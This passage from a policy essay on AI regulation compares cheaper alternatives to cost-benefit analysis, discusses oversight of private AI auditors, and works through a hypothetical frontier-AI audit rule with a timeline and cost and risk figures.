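An agency could use one of three simpler methods instead of a full cost-benefit analysis:

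| Substitute | What the agency would publish for an audit rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Why it expects audits to help, and its replies to objections | Readers can't tell how large a cost the agency would accept |
| Cost-effectiveness | The cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, such as finding half of all planted faults | The goal itself may not be worth its cost |
| A standard set by statute | Evidence that the rule meets the standard Congress chose | Congress may choose badly and update the standard slowly |

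If a reporting requirement costs little to comply with, it is enough for the agency to state its reasons for imposing it. Cost-effectiveness analysis suits a security standard, because different methods of protecting model weights can be tested against the same simulated attacks.

American air pollution law shows how a statutory standard can work. It lets the EPA set limits without putting a dollar value on better health. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), studies have credited the law with unparalleled health benefits at a high cost. A statutory standard changes what people argue about in court, but companies and advocacy groups still sue over these limits very often.

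Congress knows far less about frontier AI than it knew about soot. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and add specific rules as they learn more. They assume that safety practices are still immature and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. Both assumptions seem plausible, though the second depends on the government hiring good staff.

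The cost of complying with a broad principle is almost impossible to estimate in advance. "Keep models secure" might cost a developer $1 million or $500 million, depending on who interprets it. The agency could publish a short analysis with the principle, then a fuller one when it issued guidance or made enforcement decisions that showed what the principle required.

### Private auditors and standard-setters

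Under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would do much of this interpretation, and their decisions could cost more than the government's rule. If each day of delay costs $133 million, an organisation that added ten days of testing before one large developer's release would cost that developer $1.3 billion, over six times the yearly cost of the audit rule.

Ball would rely on competition to control these costs. In his plan, the government could license many private bodies with different prices, methods and technical standards, and developers could choose among them or stay out. This gives certifiers a good reason not to waste developers' money but much less reason to protect outsiders, because a developer may prefer the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against competition on leniency, but the government would still need evidence of how much risk remains under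 each standard.

Private bodies should not have to write a full impact analysis for every audit. An auditor who finds a security flaw is applying a standard to one company and needs only to give written reasons. Changing a general standard is much closer to making a rule. If the change could cost $100 million a year or delay a release by a week, the organisation should file the page of assumptions with the Under Secretary, who would publish it and could reject the change. The filing requirement should also cover changes that weaken a standard, since those add risk for people who have no say in choosing the auditor.

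American stock exchanges already work under a similar system. They write their own rules but must file proposed changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment. If an agency copies a private standard into a binding rule, the agency should do the cost-benefit analysis itself. Otherwise, it could avoid that duty by letting a private committee write the expensive parts of the rule.

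Auditors would reasonably object that these filings slow their response to new dangers, but they could use the two-page emergency form and file the rest later. Small organisations might also struggle with the paperwork, which is a good reason to apply the duty only to large changes.

### An audit rule from start to finish

Suppose Congress orders the Under Secretary to write an audit rule for frontier developers and adopts all six changes. The schedule might look like this:

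| Day | Document | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Statute | Congress |
| 30 | Four-page comparison of options, open to comments for 20 days | Under Secretary |
| 80 | Draft rule, impact analysis, page of assumptions and secret annex | Under Secretary |
| 110 | Technical opinion, and public statement on the annex | Technical body; cleared reader |
| 125 | Written decision on the draft | OIRA |
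| 130 | Proposed rule, with the log and all earlier documents except the annex | Under Secretary |
| 190 | Last public comments | Anyone |
| 230 | Revised rule and analysis | Under Secretary |
| 260 | Second written decision | OIRA |
| 265 | Final rule, updated page of assumptions, complete log and a plan for checking results | Under Secretary |
| 325 | Rule takes effect | |

The early comparison follows a suggestion in the Cato Institute article, which argues that agencies usually publish their analysis too late for comments to change the basic approach. Rough numbers are enough at this stage. With a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $4 billion a year:

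| Option | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | $1 million | 1% | $39 million |
| Basic audits | $200 million | 10% | $200 million |
| Thorough audits | $500 million | 15% | $100 million |

The Under Secretary chooses basic audits. The draft assumes that auditors will find half of the dangerous faults, but in the technical body's trial they find only 40 per cent of the planted ones. This lowers the share of risk removed from 10 to 8 per cent and the net benefit from $200 million to $120 million. The cleared reader reports that the secret annex supports the published range for the chance of disaster.

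During OIRA's review, a White House adviser asks for a higher spending threshold that would exempt two of the five companies. The log records the request. Because the change would weaken the rule, the Under Secretary has to recalculate its costs and benefits. Exempting the two companies would save $80 million, but if they account for 30 per cent of the risk, it would also give up $96 million of benefits. The Under Secretary keeps the original threshold and publishes the calculation with the proposed rule.

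One large developer then comments that audits would delay its releases by a total of four days a year, and supplies project records to support this. At $133 million a day, the delay would cost $533 million, and the rule would have a net cost of $413 million a year. The Under Secretary revises the rule so that auditors can start work during training. This cuts the delay to half a day, which would cost $67 million, and leaves a net benefit of $53 million a year.

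The final rule breaks even at a yearly chance of disaster of about 0.33 per cent, which is still within the disputed range of 0.1 to 1 per cent. The last page of assumptions has to state this plainly, and the Under Secretary has to explain why the evidence supports a higher figure. OIRA can dispute the explanation in its second written decision, but if it doesn't respond by day 260, the Under Secretary may publish the rule.

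This schedule takes 85 days longer than the 180 days the FRONTIER Act allows. Congress could give the agency nine months for the audit rule and ask for a simple reporting duty, with a two-page analysis, within three months. The first reports could then arrive before the agency has to finish estimating the risk.
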